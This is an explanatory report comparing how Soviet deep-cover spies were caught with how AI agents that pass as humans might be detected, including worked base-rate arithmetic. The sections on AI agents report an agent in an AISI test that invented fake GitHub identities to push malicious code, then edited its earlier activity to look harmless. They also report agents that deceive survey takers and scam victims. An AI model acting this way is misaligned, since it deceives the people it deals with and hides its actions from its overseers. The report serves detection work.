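# Lessons from catching deep-cover spies for detecting AI agents posing as humans

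## Deep-cover spies and AI agents that pass as people

An illegal, or deep-cover spy, is an intelligence officer who lives abroad under a false identity, with no visible tie to the state that sent them. The Soviet Union ran the best-known programme of illegals and Russia has continued it, so Western counterintelligence services have had about a century of practice at finding them, and many failures to learn from. AI agents, a much newer kind of impostor, are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction. Some of them now answer surveys, open accounts and hold conversations while passing as human. They are hard to detect partly for the same reason illegals are, because their claims about who they are sound plausible and most people who make similar claims are telling the truth.

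### Illegals and their legends

Most spies are not illegals. *How Spies Operate*, a public guide from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, distinguishes intelligence officers, who belong to a service, from the sources who secretly pass them information. Many officers work abroad as diplomats or trade delegates. The host country then knows their names and which government employs them, though it may not know their real job. If it finds out, diplomatic immunity protects them. Illegals work without an embassy post or diplomatic immunity.

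A recruited source inside an organisation poses a different problem, because their identity is genuine and only their loyalty is hidden. In 1955 James Morrison, a real constable in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, offered his services to the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, because he was in debt. MI5 calls such a source an "agent", while in the United States the word means a member of the FBI or CIA. This report uses a third meaning, from computing.

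Soviet services had practical reasons to prefer illegals. Studies in Intelligence's *The Illegals* (2025), a CIA officer's review of a history by the journalist Shaun Walker, traces the method to the years before other states recognised the Soviet government, when it had no embassies to place officers in. Illegals could also remain in a country if war closed the embassies.

The method depends on the legend, an invented life story backed by documents and habits that support the false identity. Bulhak, writing on Polish and British archives, notes that illegals typically carry papers of a nationality other than their own and may impersonate a real person, living or dead. *The Soviet intelligence illegals program in the face of counterintelligence pressure* (Riehle, 2026) provides the fullest recent evidence on how services built legends. Riehle, a former US counterintelligence analyst, examined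 sixty-two illegals whom Soviet services sent, or meant to send, to the United States and Canada. Much of the detail comes from notes that the KGB archivist Vasiliy Mitrokhin secretly copied from operational files.

One of the sixty-two was Dalibar Valoušek, a Czechoslovak border guard whom recruiters approached in Prague in 1955. He and his wife trained for two years under the names of two dead Germans from the Sudetenland. In 1957 the KGB sent them to West Germany to improve their German and get used to life in the West. They emigrated to Canada in 1960, became citizens in 1967 and moved to New York in 1968, thirteen years after recruiters first approached him. Each stage gave them something they needed for the next. By then their Canadian citizenship and years of residence were real, and only the earliest part of their story was false.

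Mikhail Vasenkov took a similar route through Spain and Peru. He arrived in Peru on a Uruguayan passport in 1976, became a citizen three years later, and moved to New York in the 1980s. Several of the Russian officers exposed in 2022 and 2023 had built their legends in Brazil. A marriage could also be part of the legend. According to the literary site Lit Hub, Andrei Bezrukov and Elena Vavilova were already married when they left the Soviet Union separately in 1987, staged a first meeting in Canada, and married again under their new names. They raised two sons there before the family moved to the United States for a place at Harvard.

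A legend also needs backstopping, meaning records and contacts that will confirm the story if somebody checks. In the 1960s the KGB withdrew a couple from Mexico after they visited the US consulate there without permission, because headquarters feared that their legend had too little backstopping to survive a closer look. Riehle describes illegals as hard to recruit and train, their legends as costly and their operations as fragile. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, makes the same point about the Russian illegals whom the FBI arrested in 2010, and adds that digital records have made the work harder. A service could spend the money and still gain little. Albert Dittrich, an East German who lived in the United States from 1978 as "Jack Barsky", the name of a boy who had died at ten, spent his whole career as an illegal trying to obtain an American passport.

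### AI agents and the places where they pass as people

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce more of it. On its own, it answers a question and stops. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, define an agent as a system that uses such a model to pursue a goal, perceiving its surroundings, planning, and acting through tools in a loop. In the agent they built to fill in web surveys, software collects the page's code and visible text, a screenshot and a history of earlier steps, then works out which actions the page allows and which answers each field accepts. The model chooses an action and drafts the answers, another layer of software clicks and types, and the cycle starts again on the changed page. When a click fails, the software records the failure in the history and the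 model plans again. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, treat this ability to adapt as one of the main differences between agents and older bots, which follow a fixed script.

An agent's operator is the person, company or state that runs it, and corresponds to the spy's home service. An AI impostor is an agent that others are led to believe is human. Its equivalent of a legend can contain very little detail. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) describe a survey experiment from early 2026 in which a written prompt gave each agent a sex, an age and an instruction to identify as human. Running one agent through one survey cost at most $1.81, and in some cases only the electricity, excluding hardware and setup time.

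Agents can pass as people in surveys and on social media, where they join the fake accounts that states already run. In September 2026, *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) described promoter accounts whose personal replies and voice notes may come from AI. This is uncertain because recipients have little evidence to go on, and Arntz was writing for Malwarebytes, a company that sells protection against online threats. Agents that can hold private conversations are also useful for fraud. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026), published in the trade magazine *Accounting Today* in August, reported on a study of romance scams in which bots got people to install a dubious app 46% of the time, compared with 18% for humans.

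Online services that let anyone register are exposed in the same way. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which an agent set up accounts under several invented identities on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. It used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept a malicious change. The maintainer refused. 凤凰网's *AI开小号骗人，被大学生抓包了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, covers the experience of Sinan Can Demir, a computer scientist who had joined the project and noticed the suspicious code. The account that had submitted it argued with him at length. Then a "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer from Germany, said she had checked the code and found it safe. Demir learned only after AISI's investigation that neither person existed. Banks and shops face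 a less dramatic version of the problem, because agents can easily log in and fill in forms. Both tasks were among those for which Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions of an agent operating a browser.

An AI agent could also pass as a job applicant or a student. A remote employer may know an applicant only through a CV, written tests and a video call, and an online university may know a student only through a log-in and submitted coursework. The agent can supply the text in both settings, and a person can stand in for it when someone wants to see a face.

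### Four cases that look alike

An agent acts alone when it deals with people directly, without a human intermediary. Its operator may have told it to pose as a person, as Rilla and colleagues did for their experiment, or may know nothing about it. AISI had not told its agent to deceive anybody; the agent invented identities while pursuing its assigned task. However, the institute had given it open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and could not establish when the agent was treating the exercise as fiction.

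An agent may instead work behind a front person, a real human who lends a name, documents or a face to an identity that someone or something else uses. The front person might sit through the job interview and show a passport, after which the agent does the work and writes the messages. Every document in these cases can be authentic. A victim of identity theft is not a front person in this sense, because they lent nothing. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, stole the identities of two living Americans and sent a couple to the United States under their names in 1958.

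People who use AI for help differ from agents that pass as people. Panda and colleagues contrast a fully autonomous agent with a survey respondent who puts the questions to a model and copies out the answers. That respondent is a real person who makes the final check on what is submitted. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) describes a range from revising a person's own text to an agent imitating an entire respondent, and there is no natural point where help becomes replacement. A student who has a model write an essay may well be cheating but is still the person named on the enrolment form.

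Finally, an agent may act openly for its user. Cloudflare, which carries and filters a large share of web traffic, has a scheme called Signed Agents that lets agents identify themselves to websites with a cryptographic signature. Some agents disclose what they are without such a scheme. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a set of experiments on AI use in surveys, reports that browser agents often said they were AI and declined surveys meant for humans.

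An agent that doesn't disclose that it is an AI is not necessarily an impostor either. If a woman sends an agent to renew her insurance with her own log-in, the insurer is right about who its customer is, although the clicks come from software. A detector that looks only for software will flag her agent as well as a real impostor, and it will miss the front person in the interview. Its success therefore depends on which of the four cases the organisation wanted to find.

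### Where the two problems differ

An illegal has the same body under every name. In the 1950s the KGB told Vladimir Grinchenko, an illegal in Argentina, to apply for a US passport, then dropped the plan when it learned that the FBI already had his fingerprints from an earlier posting on a Soviet merchant ship. An AI agent has no fingerprints to match, which helps its operator, but it also can't appear in person if someone asks to meet it.

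An illegal also has a childhood, which could be useful as well as something to hide. The KGB chose Yevgeniy Brik for work in North America partly because he had lived in New York as a boy and spoke English with a credible local accent. Officers without that background had to learn a country by living there. Leonid Dubonosov, for example, spent three years in the United States learning to be an American before the GRU planned to send him to Japan. An AI agent has no early life to hide or draw on. It has its model's second-hand knowledge of many countries and professions, far more than any one officer could learn, and can use all of it from the start.

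The two problems differ even more in scale. Riehle's sixty-two illegals cover roughly half a century of work by two large services, while Rilla and colleagues completed 360 agent runs in about three weeks. The comparison is rough, because answering a survey is a far smaller task than living undercover in New York for a decade. Still, an operator who needs many shallow impostors can create them, and can copy any persona that works.

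Exposure is much worse for a spy than for an AI agent. Brik had confessed to the Canadian authorities and was working for them when Morrison, the constable with the debts, sold his name to the KGB. Moscow called him home, arrested him on arrival and kept him in prison for fifteen years. Maria Dobrova, a GRU illegal in New York, killed herself in 1963 after the FBI approached her. The services suffered too, since one exposure could halt several other operations, and Riehle argues that this made them cautious about sending anyone. When an AI agent is exposed, its operator may lose an account. When someone challenged AISI's agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. It had also left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. Several agents can therefore use one online identity in turn, whereas the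 KGB could hardly have replaced a man whose neighbours knew his face.

### Three checks and three rates

Investigators can use the same three checks on both kinds of impostor. Background verification compares a claimed past with records and people that the claimant does not control, such as a birth register or a former employer. A cultural probe is a question or situation that a real member of a group handles without thinking but an outsider should get wrong. For example, an interviewer might ask someone who claims to have grown up in a small town how children there got to school. A behavioural consistency check compares what someone does over time with what one would expect from their claimed identity. It would flag a self-described night-shift nurse who answers every message within seconds, at all hours, for weeks.

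Any of these checks can miss an impostor or flag a genuine person, so a single accuracy figure is not very informative. The hit rate is the share of impostors that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine people that it flags. The base rate is the share of impostors among everyone being checked, and it does not depend on the check.

A result from Choudhary and colleagues shows why all three matter. They trained detectors on equal numbers of human, scripted-bot and agent sessions, so the base rate of agents was one third. One detector, which used only the straightness of the cursor's path, labelled every session an agent. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate were therefore both 100%, and a third of the sessions it flagged were agents, the same share expected from picking sessions at random.

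The base rate also depends on what counts as an impostor. A university that counts every student who has polished an essay with AI will report a much higher rate than one that counts only agents enrolled under invented names, even if the two have identical students.

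## What first gave deep-cover spies away

No service can run such checks on everyone in the country, so a case against an illegal starts with a first lead, the fact that first makes investigators suspect a particular person. The evidence that proves the case usually comes later and from a different source. For instance, investigators may get a surname from a defector, use it to work out where to hide a microphone, and record a confession five years later.

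### How the Soviet services lost their illegals

Riehle's sixty-two cases run from the Second World War to the end of the Soviet Union. Mitrokhin had no access to records on illegals run by the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, so Riehle reconstructs those cases mainly from declassified American and Canadian files. Press reports and memoirs by former illegals fill some of the gaps.

Riehle attributes most failures of the GRU's deep-cover operations to officers who defected or whom Western services recruited, and one such loss could lead to the next. The FBI arrested Kaarlo Tuomi, a GRU illegal, almost as soon as he arrived in February 1959, and ran him as a double agent for three years. His information helped the FBI identify Leonard Lebedinskiy, who was living in the United States as "Richard Hauta". When the FBI interviewed Lebedinskiy in 1961, he identified Maria Dobrova, who was working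 as a cosmetologist in New York.

The Soviet services learned to pull people out early. In December 1945 Moscow recalled Iskhak Akhmerov, who was handling sources inside the US government, because a go-between, Elizabeth Bentley, had talked to the Americans, even though she did not know his name or address. The KGB also had to change whom it recruited. In the 1940s and 1950s it had relied on people who had emigrated to the Soviet Union before the war, either recruiting them or giving their names to others to use. Few of those identities remained by 1960, so it turned to Czechoslovaks and East Germans. It sent fewer illegals to North America after that, but Mitrokhin's notes mention more than 75 whom it trained and sent to other countries in the 1970s.

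### Fifteen cases

The table lists fifteen of the better documented cases by year of exposure. "Insider" means that an officer of the spy's home service, or someone who worked for it, told the other side. "Not established" covers leads that are still secret or that published accounts leave unclear. Riehle is the source for the cases up to 1977, and the FBI's account adds detail on Abel. The last row is the Dultsev family, whom The Washington Times (2025) describes as Russian illegals arrested in Slovenia and later exchanged for an American reporter.

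| Case | Years under cover | First lead | Evidence that later proved the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zalman Litvin, as "Ignacy Witczak" | 1939–45 | Insider: Igor Gouzenko, who defected in Ottawa | None in court; he escaped FBI surveillance and left |
| Yevgeniy Brik, as "David Soboloff" | 1951–53 | Own confession to a lover, who persuaded him to go to the authorities | His own account |
| Zoya Kornich | 1956 | Records: apparently a check at the US–Canadian border | False Canadian passport; deportation, no spying trial |
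| Jack Soble | 1941–57 | Insider: Boris Morros, one of his agents | Ten years of monitoring with Morros's help |
| William Fisher, alias Rudolf Abel | 1948–57 | Insider: Reino Häyhänen, his assistant | Häyhänen's identification, false papers, spy equipment |
| Leonard Lebedinskiy, as "Richard Hauta" | 1958–61 | Mixed: Tuomi's information and FBI analysis of airmail | FBI interview, after which he became a double agent |
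| Maria Dobrova | 1954–63 | Insider: Lebedinskiy | Surveillance, then her own account |
| Aleksandr Sokolov and "Joy Ann Garber" | 1958–63 | Insider, unconfirmed: possibly Dmitriy Polyakov of the GRU | No verdict; the government ended the trial and deported them |
| Vadim and Larisa Mayorov | 1962–70 | Not established: the FBI alerted Argentina | Years of surveillance, then questioning |
| Mihal Mihalcin | 1961–71 | Contact with a KGB officer whom Canadian police were watching | His confession and his cipher book |
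| Dalibar Valoušek, as "Rudolf Herrmann" | 1957–77 | Not established | He cooperated when the FBI confronted him |
| Czech hotel doorman in San Francisco | To about 1990 | Insider, unconfirmed: a tip from a European service through the CIA | Hidden camera filmed him receiving coded radio messages |
| Albert Dittrich, as "Jack Barsky" | 1978–97; spied until 1988 | Insider: Mitrokhin's notes | Hidden microphone recorded his admission |
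| Four couples in the US network of 2010 | 1980s or 1990s to 2010 | Insider, not officially confirmed: Aleksandr Poteyev | Hidden messages, filmed handovers of cash |
| Dultsev family | To the 2020s | Not established | Exchange of prisoners with Russia |

Eight of the fifteen leads came, or probably came, from insiders, and Lebedinskiy's came partly from one. Brik gave himself up, a border crossing exposed Kornich, and Mihalcin met an embassy officer whom the police were already following. No case began with intercepted messages alone, a report from a neighbour or colleague, or a cultural mistake.

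Intercepts damaged the programme indirectly. Venona, the American effort to decrypt Soviet telegrams, helped identify the British diplomat Guy Burgess as a Soviet agent in 1951. Riehle thinks the British investigation that followed was part of the reason Moscow recalled Valeriy Makayev, an illegal in the United States who was supposed to handle Burgess.

### Abel and the hollow nickel

In June 1953 a Brooklyn newsboy found a real clue when he dropped a nickel that felt too light and it fell apart. Inside was a tiny photograph of ten columns of numbers. According to the FBI's *Rudolph Ivanovich Abel (Hollow Nickel Case)*, the Bureau heard about it from a detective whose colleague's daughter knew the boy. Agents questioned the two women who had given him the change and showed photographs of the coin at novelty shops. They also asked earlier Soviet-bloc defectors, who could not help. For four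 years the FBI had good reason to think that someone in New York was receiving coded messages, but it had no suspect.

The coin belonged to Reino Häyhänen, a KGB illegal living as Eugene Maki, an American whose family had left Idaho in the 1920s. Riehle reports that he had spent it. He also pocketed operational funds, fought in bars and beat his wife. When Moscow called him home in 1957 to account for his failures, he stopped in Paris and telephoned the US embassy. Agents then found a hollow Finnish coin at his house that resembled the nickel. His knowledge of Soviet codes let the FBI laboratory decode the message in the photograph, which congratulated him on his safe arrival, by 3 June.

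Häyhänen knew his superior only as "Mark" and had no address for him, but he remembered that Mark had once taken him to a storeroom for photographic supplies near Clark and Fulton Streets in Brooklyn. This led the FBI to 252 Fulton Street, where a photographer called Emil Goldfus had rented a studio and a storeroom. Goldfus had left in April, telling others in the building that his doctor had ordered a holiday for his sinuses.

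Agents watched the building. On 28 May a nervous man who resembled Mark sat in the park opposite, but they let him walk away because they did not want to follow the wrong person. On 13 June they saw lights in the studio and followed the man who came out to a hotel, where he had registered as Martin Collins. Häyhänen recognised him in a hidden-camera photograph. Immigration officers arrested him on 21 June. He had birth certificates in the names of Martin Collins and Emil Goldfus, and the real Goldfus had died in infancy.

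The prisoner, William Fisher, became famous under the name Rudolf Abel. Mitrokhin thought the fame undeserved because Fisher had accomplished little beyond his main task of establishing himself. But Fisher had lived in the United States for nine years, and the FBI caught him because of his assistant's failings.

### A surname in Mitrokhin's notes

Jack Barsky had stopped working for the KGB before the FBI went looking for him. Late in 1988 the KGB ordered him home because, according to the BBC's *Jack Barsky*, it believed, apparently wrongly, that the FBI had discovered him. Barsky had a small daughter in New York and stayed. He wrote to the KGB that he had AIDS and could get treatment only in America.

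Barsky's exposure came from Mitrokhin, whom British intelligence brought out of Russia in 1992. The CIA had already turned Mitrokhin away several times, according to *KGB defector turned to Britain only after US rejected him several times*, so the lead might easily never have arrived. His archive produced 3,500 counterintelligence reports, which The Spectator (2025) says went to 36 countries, but it offered very little on this case. CBS News' *The Spy Among Us* (2015) reports that the FBI had the last name Barsky but no idea who or where he was.

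The best candidate was a Jack Barsky who worked with computers in New Jersey. Joe Reilly, the FBI agent on the case, told CBS News that Barsky was also suspicious because he had applied for a Social Security number late in life, which was strange for an educated man. Barsky had dirtied his face before applying and told the clerk that he had worked on a farm and never needed a number.

Years of watching Barsky turned up no sign that he was still spying, even after the FBI bought the house next door. In *Afterword*, his contribution to Barsky's memoir, Reilly describes posing as a birdwatcher on a hillside from the summer of 1993 and seeing Barsky plant shrubs and teach his daughter basketball. The FBI did find a false clue. Barsky had a friend from Cuba who rented an apartment to a Soviet diplomat, so investigators wondered whether Barsky might be running an international spy ring. They eventually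 accepted that Barsky and his friend from Cuba were just friends.

Justice Department lawyers agreed that Barsky was a Soviet agent using a dead child's identity, but Reilly writes that they refused to support listening devices because the FBI could not show that he was still spying. The FBI director had to intervene. Within weeks after the devices were installed, Barsky argued with his wife in the kitchen and told her about his work for the KGB and what he had risked by staying. The FBI stopped his car in May 1997.

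### The network that the FBI arrested in 2010

The FBI learned in about 2000 of the spies arrested in 2010, several sets of Russians living in the United States as Americans, according to CBS News' *Russian spies living among us*. Its source was most likely Aleksandr Poteyev, a senior officer in Directorate S, which runs illegals for Russia's foreign intelligence service. Accounts differ on whether he volunteered to the Americans around 1999 or they recruited him over unpaid taxes. Russian newspapers first blamed a Colonel Shcherbakov. Poteyev left Russia in June 2010, just before the arrests, and a Russian court convicted him of treason in absentia in 2011. Reports also connect him with the exposure of the Anschlags, a couple who worked as illegals in Germany. His role is well supported, although the US government has not published an account of it.

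The FBI did not make its arrests for another ten years. It concentrated at first on four couples, including Richard and Cynthia Murphy in New Jersey. Agents learned how the couples communicated when they searched the Murphys' home while the family was on holiday. They found floppy disks that looked blank and a piece of paper with a 27-character password. After some trial and error, the password opened a program for hiding messages inside ordinary images. From then on, CBS News reports, the FBI could read everything that passed between the Murphys and Moscow. The Register (2010), drawing on the criminal complaint, reported that the New Jersey search yielded more than a hundred hidden messages.

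The rest of the proof came from cash deliveries. In 2004 Christopher Metsos, a courier from Moscow, exchanged identical bags with a Russian diplomat on the stairs of a railway station in New York. He gave Murphy $175,000 the same day and then buried another $60,000 at a rest stop north of the city. The FBI, which had put a tracker on his rental car, dug up the money, reburied it and left a camera. Two years later Michael Zottoli, another of the illegals, bought a shovel with his wife and came to collect the money.

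The illegals were not especially careful in public. When Murphy had to pass cash to Zottoli, whom he had never met, he walked up to the wrong man at Columbus Circle and tried the recognition phrase, "Uncle Paul sends his love". The FBI was already filming him. The couples went to Fourth of July parties, and Alan Kohler of the FBI said none of their neighbours ever suspected them.

The arrests came on 27 June 2010. The Department of Justice's *Sealed Complaint* (2010) identifies the Murphys and several other defendants only by a number and an alias.

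### What could distort the tally

The table omits undiscovered spies, some of whom were good. George Koval of the GRU arrived in the United States in 1940, joined the army and worked on the atomic bomb project at Oak Ridge. He left in 1948, and Riehle notes that the FBI did not know about him until 1955. The CIA hired both members of a Soviet couple who had posed as refugees in Iran, and it is unclear whether American counterintelligence ever learned who they were. Barsky told the BBC that ten or twelve others had trained when he did and that some could still be in place. After the 2010 arrests, Frank Figliuzzi of the FBI told The Washington Times (2011) that it would be "foolhardy" to think there were no other networks.

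These undiscovered spies do not support the idea that slips expose illegals, because no slip exposed them. They could change how much importance we give to insiders, who can betray only the people they know about. The evidence is also biased towards insiders because so much of it comes from Mitrokhin. An illegal whom a suspicious clerk or border guard sent home as an ordinary immigration offender might never appear in a history of espionage, and Kornich nearly fits that description.

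Secrecy also makes it hard to learn what first gave these spies away. The FBI released more than 1,000 pages on the 2010 network, but ABC News' *FBI Russian Spy Videos Released* (2011) describes them as highly redacted. In 1964 the government abandoned its case against Sokolov and "Garber" when the defence asked for the addresses of all the witnesses, one of whom was Tuomi. A service with a source in Moscow has good reason to let people credit luck or routine police work, so the leads that are still secret are more likely to have come from insiders or intercepts than from the spies' own mistakes.

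The Czech doorman's case has both problems. Politico Magazine's *He Came to Spy on America* (2026) traces the tip to an unnamed small European country, whose intelligence service passed it to the CIA. Bill Kinane, who oversaw the FBI investigation, assumed that the tip came from a defector but did not know. The FBI told the Czech that he had done nothing to give himself away and that the problem was in his own service. This may well have been true, but it was also a tactful thing to tell a proud officer whom the FBI hoped to recruit.

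Crediting insiders with these catches can also understate the role of records. Häyhänen's tip would have been much less useful without a building whose tenants the FBI could check. The surname Mitrokhin supplied fitted Jack Barsky better once agents knew he had applied late for a Social Security number. Records also helped investigators disprove other cover identities, including Gordon Lonsdale's in Britain and the Brazilian identity of the Russian officer Sergey Cherkasov. In each of these cases, though, investigators already had someone to check.

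The FBI did try searching for deep-cover spies without a name to start from. In 1965 and 1966, Riehle reports, it started three programmes based on what it had learned from informants and earlier cases. One searched the immigration service's punch cards, another looked for people who received money from Swiss banks, and the third looked for European immigrants to Canada who had then obtained American visas there. By 1970, none had found a deep-cover spy. Riehle suggests few may have been left to find, so it is hard to judge the method by this result.

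Record checks also stopped illegals without catching them, which a table of exposures leaves out. Barsky needed an American passport for the KGB's original plan. At the passport office in New York, an official handed him a questionnaire with a question about which high school he had attended. He could name one, but nobody there would have heard of him. He pretended to lose his temper at the red tape and left, and the official apparently suspected nothing. The plan failed, and the BBC reports that without a passport he could do only low-level intelligence work.

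### Slips that nobody reported

Twelve of the fifteen cases have a known or probable first lead, and none of those leads was a slip in the spy's performance. This is fair support for the claim that illegals were seldom caught by their performance alone, but the sample is small. Even if slips had supplied 22% of all first leads, a random sample of twelve would include none about one time in twenty. These cases are also not a random sample, since nearly all come from North America and most of the spies had trained for years. Less prepared spies did worse. For example, Karl Meier, a German agent who landed in England in 1940, gave himself away almost at once.

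The illegals in the table made mistakes too. When people told Barsky he had an accent, he said his mother was German and the family had spoken German at home. This was a good answer because it was true of many real Americans. CBS News reports that nobody questioned his claim to come from New Jersey. Häyhänen's drinking companions saw a man who got into fights, and they had no reason to suspect he was a Soviet spy.

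The San Francisco case comes closest to a direct test, because the observer was a professional who knew what he was looking for. An FBI agent moved in next to the Czech doorman under a false name and spent more than a year as his friend, cycling round the city and going out for beers with him. According to Politico Magazine, the FBI still had no strong proof beyond the original tip until the camera caught him with his radio in 1989. Some of the agents had meanwhile decided that his enthusiasm for New Age spirituality was fake, but it turned out to be sincere.

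## Estimating the odds before checking anyone

The FBI agent who befriended the Czech doorman was watching one man whom a tip had already singled out. Officials without a tip have to check a whole population, and nearly everyone they check will be genuine. The meaning of a positive result therefore depends on both the base rate and the quality of the check. Britain's screening of refugees during the Second World War left enough figures to work out what a positive result meant there.

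### Screening at the Royal Victoria Patriotic School

In May 1940 British officials began questioning foreign arrivals at the ports, in case there were German spies among the refugees. The interviews were brief and inconsistent, and according to The National Archives, officials soon recognised that they were inadequate. In January 1941 the government opened a central camp, officially named the London Reception Centre, in the Royal Victoria Patriotic School in Wandsworth, south London. Photiadou's *Detention of Nonenemy Civilians Escaping to Britain during the Second World War* explains that it was a detention camp, where arrivals stayed until MI5 cleared them, even if nothing about them looked suspicious.

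Detention was compulsory for most people from friendly and neutral countries, so a spy could not decline the interview. Allied diplomats, British subjects, Americans and Russians were usually exempt. Port officers sent people they suspected to a separate MI5 interrogation centre, Camp 020, so the school dealt mainly with arrivals who had passed an initial check at the port.

The examiners knew the refugees' home countries. Most of the examiners had worked in British consulates there before the occupation, according to the Secret WW2 Learning Network's *MI5's London Reception Centre* (2025), an information board by a British charity. MI5 questioned each person first and passed those it cleared to officers who collected military intelligence. Staff also searched luggage and indexed what earlier arrivals had told them so that they could compare new stories with it.

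The interviews grew longer. An MI5 officer dealt with three or four detainees a day in October 1941, but only one a day by February 1943. The average stay rose from a day in January 1941 to eleven days in August 1942. Some of the extra time went into gathering information for the armed services, which wanted to hear about ports and defences in occupied Europe, so even a genuine fisherman could be questioned for several days.

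### One agent for every six people held

About 34,000 people had passed through the school by May 1945. Photiadou reports that the authorities kept fewer than 300 of them in detention and later confirmed fifty as enemy agents. Three more agents are known to have got through. The Secret WW2 Learning Network gives similar figures, with almost 33,000 people released, at least fifty agents identified and the same three missed.

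If we take 300 as the number held, the three rates follow directly:

- The base rate was 53 known agents in 34,000 people, or about 0.16%.
- The hit rate was 50 out of 53, or about 94%.
- The false-alarm rate was 250 out of the 33,947 others, or about 0.7%.

These are very good rates for any check on people, but only one in six of those held was an agent, because there were so few agents and so many refugees who might be mistaken for one.

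The general rule uses odds, which compare the number of impostors with the number of genuine people:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds describe the population before the check, and the posterior odds describe the people it flagged. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. At the school, the prior odds were 53 to 33,947, or about 1 to 640, and the likelihood ratio was about 128. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of about 1 to 5, or one agent in every six people held. This result has to match the counts, since all the figures come from them. The rule is useful for applying a check with a known likelihood ratio to a population with a different base rate.

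The 94% is an upper bound, because investigators can count a missed spy only if something else exposes the spy. Two of the three known misses were Norwegians who fooled the school and then joined the Norwegian forces undetected. The British arrested them after intercepting a German radio message about their mission. Without that message, investigators would have counted them as genuine refugees, and the hit rate would look higher.

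Suppose another 47 agents got through and nobody ever found out. The hit rate would be only 50%. One in six of the people held would still be an agent, because that proportion doesn't depend on anyone who was released. But the chance that a released person was an agent would rise from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 670. An organisation that reviews only the cases it flagged could run a check like this for years without noticing how many agents it missed.

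The false-alarm rate is uncertain for a different reason. MI5 also used the school to find "undesirables", people who had lied about their past or collaborated with the Germans. One man claimed to be a Pole who had grown up in Greece. He later admitted that he was Herbert Ernst Hintz, a German farmer, and said he had deserted in 1941, which his examiners thought was probably true. Hintz was an impostor but apparently not a spy, so stopping him was a false alarm if the school was meant to catch only spies, and a hit if it was also meant to catch undesirables.

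Screening may also have lowered the base rate. The Abwehr (German military intelligence) told at least one agent, a Dutch clerk called Johannes Dronkers, about the school before he left for Britain. Photiadou suggests that knowing about the camp may have deterred less carefully planned attempts, which none of the rates would include.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The school could detain each person for days. Most organisations use quicker checks. One is the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written to advise the US government, worked out what would happen if 10,000 government employees took the test and ten of them were spies. It assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supported.

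A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms to 39 but catch only two spies. Failing the sensitive test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 5 (the likelihood ratio), while failing the strict one multiplies them by about 51. Failing the strict test is therefore much stronger evidence that a person is a spy, but the strict test is much worse at protecting the agency.

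If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the same test would be guilty, depending on the test's setting. The National Research Council had in mind people the police test because they already have some reason to suspect them of a crime. It found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per real catch far more than either the test's accuracy or its setting did.

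A first lead in a spy case changes the odds in the same way. Most people who applied late for a Social Security number were surely not spies, so Jack Barsky's late application meant little until Mitrokhin's notes supplied his surname. The FBI's card searches of the 1960s started without a lead, so even a good filter would have flagged mostly innocent immigrants.

The Council advised treating a failed screening test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often use a cheap test first and then a more accurate one on the patients it flags, but polygraph screening had no second test that was more accurate. A second check helps only if it measures something the first did not.

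### A check on 100,000 accounts

A website with 100,000 accounts might use a check for AI agents that has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, which gives the check a likelihood ratio of 45.

If 0.5% of the accounts belong to agents, the check flags 450 of the 500 agents and 1,990 of the 99,500 genuine users. About 18% of the flagged accounts therefore belong to agents, and a company that closed every flagged account would shut out more than four genuine users for each agent it removed.

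If 20% of the accounts belong to agents, the same check flags 18,000 agents and 1,600 genuine users, so about 92% of the flagged accounts are agents. Closing them looks much more reasonable. But the check now misses 2,000 agents, and an account that passes has a 2.5% chance of being one. That is five times the chance for an unchecked account at the first site.

| Check and population | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Impostors among those flagged |
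|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriotic School, 1941–45 | 0.16% | at most 94% | 0.7% | 128 | 17% |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 0.1% | 80% | 16% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 0.1% | 20% | 0.4% | 51 | 5% |
| Accounts, few agents | 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 45 | 18% |
| Accounts, many agents | 20% | 90% | 2% | 45 | 92% |

The vendor of such a check could truthfully advertise the same two rates to both sites, so each site has to find out its own base rate.

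### How common AI impostors are in surveys

Most of the recent estimates come from paid online surveys, because researchers depend on these surveys and can build tests into the questionnaire. The estimates vary widely.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,200 respondents recruited through ten platforms. An automated check of each respondent's software environment flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and 1% or fewer on every other platform. In the team's earlier test of the check, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by five kinds of agent and none of the 124 completed by humans.

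The result is impressive, but the trial was small. Zero false alarms among 124 people is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%, so every respondent flagged outside MTurk could have been a genuine person. The trial also provides little evidence about agents built to evade detection. Political scientist Sean Westwood objected that the survey company Prolific, which funded the study and employs two of its authors, has not let outside researchers examine the check. The people recruited for the study also had high approval ratings and may well be more honest than the average respondent.

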